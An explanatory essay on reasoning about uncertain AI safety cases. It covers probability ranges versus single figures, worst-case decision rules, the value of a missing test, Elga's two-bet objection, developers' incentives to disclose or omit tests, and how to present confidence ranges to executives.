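The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that ranges lead to paralysis when neither option beats the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that many people adopt ranges precisely to represent options they can't compare. A safety case can avoid paralysis more simply, because the developer carries the burden of proof. If the rule allows either action, the developer hasn't made its case and the decision-maker waits. She then approves the release only if the whole range for S is at or above 0.90, as she would under the worst-case rule. This assumes that waiting is a safe default. If the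 new model would replace a more dangerous one already in use, waiting could also cause harm, and the burden of proof would not settle the decision.

The worst-case rule can be applied to some uncertainties and not others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple AI agent that averages over uncertainties for which it has a justified prior and assumes the worst about the rest. The worst-case calculation for S likewise sets only D to its lowest value.

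A better option may also remove the disagreement. Suppose the developer could release the model to a few vetted customers, gaining 0.4 if S is true and losing 1 if it is false. The expected gain would be between 0.09 and 0.34, which is better than waiting across the whole range, so nobody using any of these rules would wait. Even someone who trusts the figure of 0.922 would prefer the limited release, worth 0.29, to full deployment, worth 0.22.

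### The value of D at which the decision changes

The decision-maker can also work out how high confidence in D would have to be, without assigning it a probability. If the areas are independent, S is 0.970 × D, so deployment is worthwhile only if:

0.970 × D ≥ 0.90, which means D ≥ 0.928

Her experts now only have to judge whether D is above or below 0.928, rather than choose between 0.93 and 0.96. Someone who can't defend a particular number may still be able to make that judgment. Dropping the independence assumption hardly changes the test. By the Fréchet bounds, S is certain to reach 0.90 if D is at least 0.93, and can't reach it if D is below 0.90.

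The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. Throughout the table, the gain is 1 and the experts' range for D is 0.80 to 0.99.

| Loss if S is false | Confidence needed in S | Confidence needed in D | With D at 0.95 | With the whole range for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.773 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.928 | Deploy | Undecided |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.979 | Wait | Undecided |
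| 30 | 0.968 | 0.997 | Wait | Wait |
| 99 | 0.99 | Impossible | Wait | Wait |

When the loss is 3 or 30, the decision is the same whether the developer uses a single probability or a range. When the loss is 99, even a perfect result in D would not be enough, because the doubts about A, B and C alone keep S below 0.99. A developer in that position should improve its other tests before arguing about D.

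The losses are also uncertain, and the people who choose the figures may not be the ones who would suffer the losses. A developer that puts the loss at 3 and a regulator that puts it at 19 could agree on every probability and still reach opposite decisions. The safety case should therefore report the gain and loss behind the 0.90 bar, so that readers can substitute their own.

### What the missing test is worth

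The decision-maker can also wait until someone has tested D. To see what a test would be worth, suppose that it always passes a safe model and always catches a dangerous one, and that her confidence in D is 0.95.

- The model passes with probability 0.95. S then rises to 0.970 and deployment has an expected gain of 0.70.
- The model fails with probability 0.05. She doesn't deploy, and the gain is 0.
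- The expected gain with the test is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.67.
- Without the test she deploys anyway, with an expected gain of 0.22.

The test is worth the difference, 0.45. It changes her decision only if the model is dangerous in D, which has probability 0.05, and it then saves her a loss of 9, so a quicker way to calculate its value is 0.05 × 9. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models would save her 90% as much, or about 0.41.

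She should be willing to give up as much as 0.45 for the test, or to accept a delay. If building the test took a year, waiting would still be better unless the delay cut the gain from release, originally 1, by about half.

The value of the test depends on D, and it is highest where the decision is closest:

| Confidence in D before the test | Decision without the test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
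| 0.80 | Wait | 0.56 |
| 0.928 | Either | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | Deploy | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | Deploy | 0.09 |

The test is worth at least 0.09 at every probability in the experts' range. If it costs less than that, everyone should agree to buy it, even if they disagree about deploying the model today. Someone who follows the worst-case rule has even more reason to buy it, because it raises her lowest expected gain from 0, which she gets by waiting, to 0.56.

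However, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) notes that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a bet on White's painted coin wins £11 on heads and loses £10 on tails, so it is worth 50p on average. After looking at the coin, someone who knows nothing about the claim painted on it has a probability range of 0 to 1 for heads. She would refuse the bet because its worst expected result is now a loss of £10. If she must decide on the bet after looking, she would pay up to 50p not to look.

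### Elga's two bets

Elga objects more generally that no acceptable rule tells people how to act when their probabilities are ranges. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. She knows in advance that she will be offered both, and she will learn nothing about H in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

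Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability for H accepts A if that probability is below 0.60 and B if it is above 0.40, so she always accepts at least one. Someone whose range is 0.10 to 0.80 may regard each bet as optional and refuse both, forgoing the certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that perfectly rational people have single probabilities.

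The decision about the model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an investor offers the developer a contract that costs it 0.5 if S is true and pays it 9.5 if S is false, whether or not it releases the model. Deployment and the contract together guarantee a gain of 0.5:

| | S is true | S is false | Expected gain over the range for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1 | −9 | −1.24 to 0.61 |
| Contract | −0.5 | 9.5 | −0.11 to 1.74 |
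| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer that applies the worst-case rule to each decision separately refuses to deploy because S might be false, then refuses the contract because S might be true. With any single probability, it would accept at least one of them. (The guarantee covers only the developer's own money. The contract does nothing for the victims of an attack.)

One way to avoid the problem is to use the midpoint of the range. The midpoint for S is 0.868, which makes the expected gain from deployment −0.32. But Elga argues that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 0.45 for a claim, it would be odd for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. In his errata, he accepts Sarah Moss's finding that the midpoint rule is worse than he had thought, because someone who follows it can bet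 in ways that match no single probability.

### Replies from planning and from sequences

Defenders of ranges have looked for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves each optional when offered alone, and Elga considers three candidates.

Under the first, acting on a range narrows it. Once someone refuses bet A, her range for H becomes 0.60 to 0.80, so she accepts bet B. He objects that her opinion would then change without new evidence. If H were "it will rain today", putting on a raincoat would make her confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket would make her confident of dry weather.

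A planning rule doesn't change the agent's beliefs. When she refuses bet A, she also plans to accept bet B, and she must then keep to that plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation Sally has just refused bet A, and in another nobody ever offered it to her. Bet B would have the same consequences for her in both, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept it in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan costs her nothing, he sees no reason for her to keep it.

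The last proposal judges whole sequences of choices, so it allows Sally to refuse either bet but not both. Elga makes the same objection here. Once Sally has refused bet A, the rule would forbid her from refusing bet B, solely because of a past choice that no longer affects anything she cares about.

Supporters of resolute choice disagree with Elga about plans. They point out that people who keep their plans can do better, by their own standards, than people who reconsider at every step. Their argument is stronger for institutions than for Sally. Elga's objection covers only agents who lose nothing by breaking a plan, and a regulator that ignores its announced plan loses the trust of the companies that relied on it.

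Two other critics, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, showed that someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. She can predict that if she accepts bet A, she will accept bet B too, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. So she accepts A. In his errata, Elga concedes that this rule escapes his argument. The developer that was offered the contract could likewise compare a certain gain of 0.5 with nothing before it makes the first decision.

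Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also defend rules that permit refusing both bets, and warn that the rule Sahlin and Weirich favour gives counterintuitive advice in other problems. The encyclopedia adds that failing to find a good decision rule would not show that ranges describe beliefs badly. Someone who can't compare two careers might make a poor series of choices as a result, but that wouldn't show that the careers were comparable.

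Elga's argument therefore doesn't rule out ranges in safety cases, but it shows the danger of making each decision separately. A board that uses ranges should consider the release, its safeguards, any insurance and further testing together.

### Who gains from leaving a test out

The developer chooses which tests to run, and how the decision-maker treats a missing test affects that choice. Suppose a perfect test for D now exists. The developer earns 1 if the decision-maker approves the release, bears none of the harm if S is false, and thinks the model has a 0.95 chance of passing.

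| How the decision-maker treats an untested D | Confidence in S | Chance of approval without the test | Chance of approval with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.970 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Uses the experts' 0.95 | 0.922 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Uses the lower end, 0.80 | 0.776 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Assumes the model is unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first two rows, the developer does better by skipping the test, since a pass gains it nothing and a failure would block the release. This is true even for the single probability, which accounts for the gap correctly. The test's value of 0.45 comes entirely from avoiding harm that this developer doesn't bear. If it did, it would have the same reason to test as the decision-maker.

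In the last two rows, the developer runs the test because it can't get approval any other way. Using the lower end of the experts' range is enough to give the developer this incentive, so the decision-maker doesn't have to pretend she knows nothing about D. She does have to check the test's quality, since a developer could pick an easy one. Starting from 0.80, a pass raises D to 0.928 only if the test catches at least 69% of dangerous models. The experts who set the lower end should also be independent of the developer, which would otherwise have a reason to argue for 0.93.

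Harsh treatment is meant to penalize missing tests, but when no test exists, as in the original example, it penalizes developers for disclosing the gap. An honest developer that lists D is refused approval and can do nothing about it quickly, while a rival that never mentions D reports 0.970 and is allowed to release.

### Why silence is sometimes bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that honest disclosure can sometimes occur without a law requiring it. Suppose four developers have each run a test for D. Their results justify confidence in D of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, and each developer may publish its result or withhold it.

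If all four developers kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.81, for each. The developers with 0.99 and 0.95 would do better by publishing, so they do. Readers now know that a silent developer has either 0.80 or 0.50, and assume 0.65. The developer with 0.80 therefore publishes as well. Only the developer with 0.50 is left, so readers can infer its number even if it doesn't publish.

The result depends on several assumptions:

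- The developers have the information, and readers know that they have it.
- They can stay silent but can't lie, because readers can verify whatever they publish.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Readers understand why someone might stay silent and draw the sceptical conclusion.
- Every developer wants readers to think its model as safe as possible.

The first assumption fails for D in the original example, where nobody has a result to disclose. It may also fail when a test exists, because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has run it. Suppose that half of all developers have no result and the other half are split equally among the four results above. Developers with 0.50 can stay silent and be mistaken for those with no result, so readers assign 0.75 to anyone who is silent. This helps the developers with 0.50 and slightly hurts those with no result, to whom readers would otherwise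 assign 0.81.

The other assumptions are also doubtful for AI models. Publishing a detailed result on cyberattacks may help attackers, and readers can seldom check whether an evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. A decision-maker can make the assumptions more realistic by requiring developers to register tests before running them and by giving outside evaluators access to the model.

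She can also reduce the penalty for honesty by having reviewers, rather than the developer, list the areas that matter, so that a rival could no longer gain by leaving out D. If a usable test exists for a listed area and the developer has not run it, she can reasonably assume the worst. If no usable test exists, she can use the experts' range and offer a limited release while someone builds one.

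### How readers respond to a range

Developers may also fear that a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, that tested this fear. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others saw the figure with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

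Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In another experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain but did not trust it or the statisticians any less.

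*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result among 10,519 participants in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a sentence that mentioned uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust by 0.26 points. In a second study in Britain, a wide range around a forecast of deaths had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or its source. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

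Individual reactions to ranges vary more than these averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These results should reassure a developer that is deciding whether to publish 0.776 to 0.961, but they give little evidence of whether readers would use the range well, because participants rated their trust and made no decisions. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this didn't change how uncertain participants thought the number was. Readers who notice that a range exists but not how wide it is would miss most of what the developer wants to tell them about D. Most of the figures were also official statistics with sampling error.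 The researchers distinguish sampling error from doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence, which is closer to the doubt a missing test creates and which they left for future work.

The experiments closest to a release decision come from intelligence analysis. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which participants read mock forecasts containing written evidence and a probability. In one study, participants found a range more useful for decisions than a single figure when the probability was high, and less useful when it was low. Looking back after the event, participants tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had been a range. That gives developers a self-interested reason to publish ranges, and possibly to make them wider than the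 evidence requires.

### Presenting confidence to executives

The people who approve a release may have little time or technical training. In their 2025 paper on confidence in AI safety cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them a diagram that rates at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. Agreement would count as high only if it included people with different incentives, such as regulators who had reviewed the case thoroughly.

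A short text with the diagram would define terms such as "unacceptable risk" by a probability and a number of deaths or a sum of money. They also suggest including a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which the evaluator gives a judgement and the reasons for it. The evaluator would confirm, among other things, that they had looked for doubts and identified what evidence could prove the claim wrong. For the four-area model, that evidence would be a failed test of long operations.

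The diagram would help an executive see that a high confidence figure rested on poor evidence. It should rate the evidence for each area separately, so that the gap in D stays visible. It should also show the range for S next to the 0.90 bar, along with the 0.928 that D would need for S to reach that bar, so that the executive can see what the decision depends on.

The wording of a probability can also affect the decision. Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance that something will go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear the chance that it won't. Following this advice, the developer would report a 4% to 22% chance that S is false. But in one study that Hart and colleagues review, people were more willing to choose an option with a vague probability, such as 10% to 30%, when the problem involved losses than when it involved gains. Negative wording might therefore make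 executives more alert to the danger but less troubled by the width of the range. In another study, "more than" a given percentage drew attention to an event happening, and "less than" drew attention to it not happening. Reporting only "more than 77% confidence in S" would be accurate but would sound more favourable than the full range.

Executives may accept a range more readily than developers expect. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing of Climate Models Projections* describes research suggesting that people want as much precision as the subject reasonably allows, and that they find a moderately imprecise estimate more credible when the event is vague and hard to model, as it is in Area D.

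Barrett and colleagues want developers to test their diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, and to keep the designers out of the feedback rounds. A trial of how to present known gaps could use the two developers that both report 0.922, although one has tested all four areas and the other has not tested D. Half of the executives would see the single figure and half would see the range. If the range helps, the executives who see it should be more likely to ask for a test of D before approving the model that lacks one.
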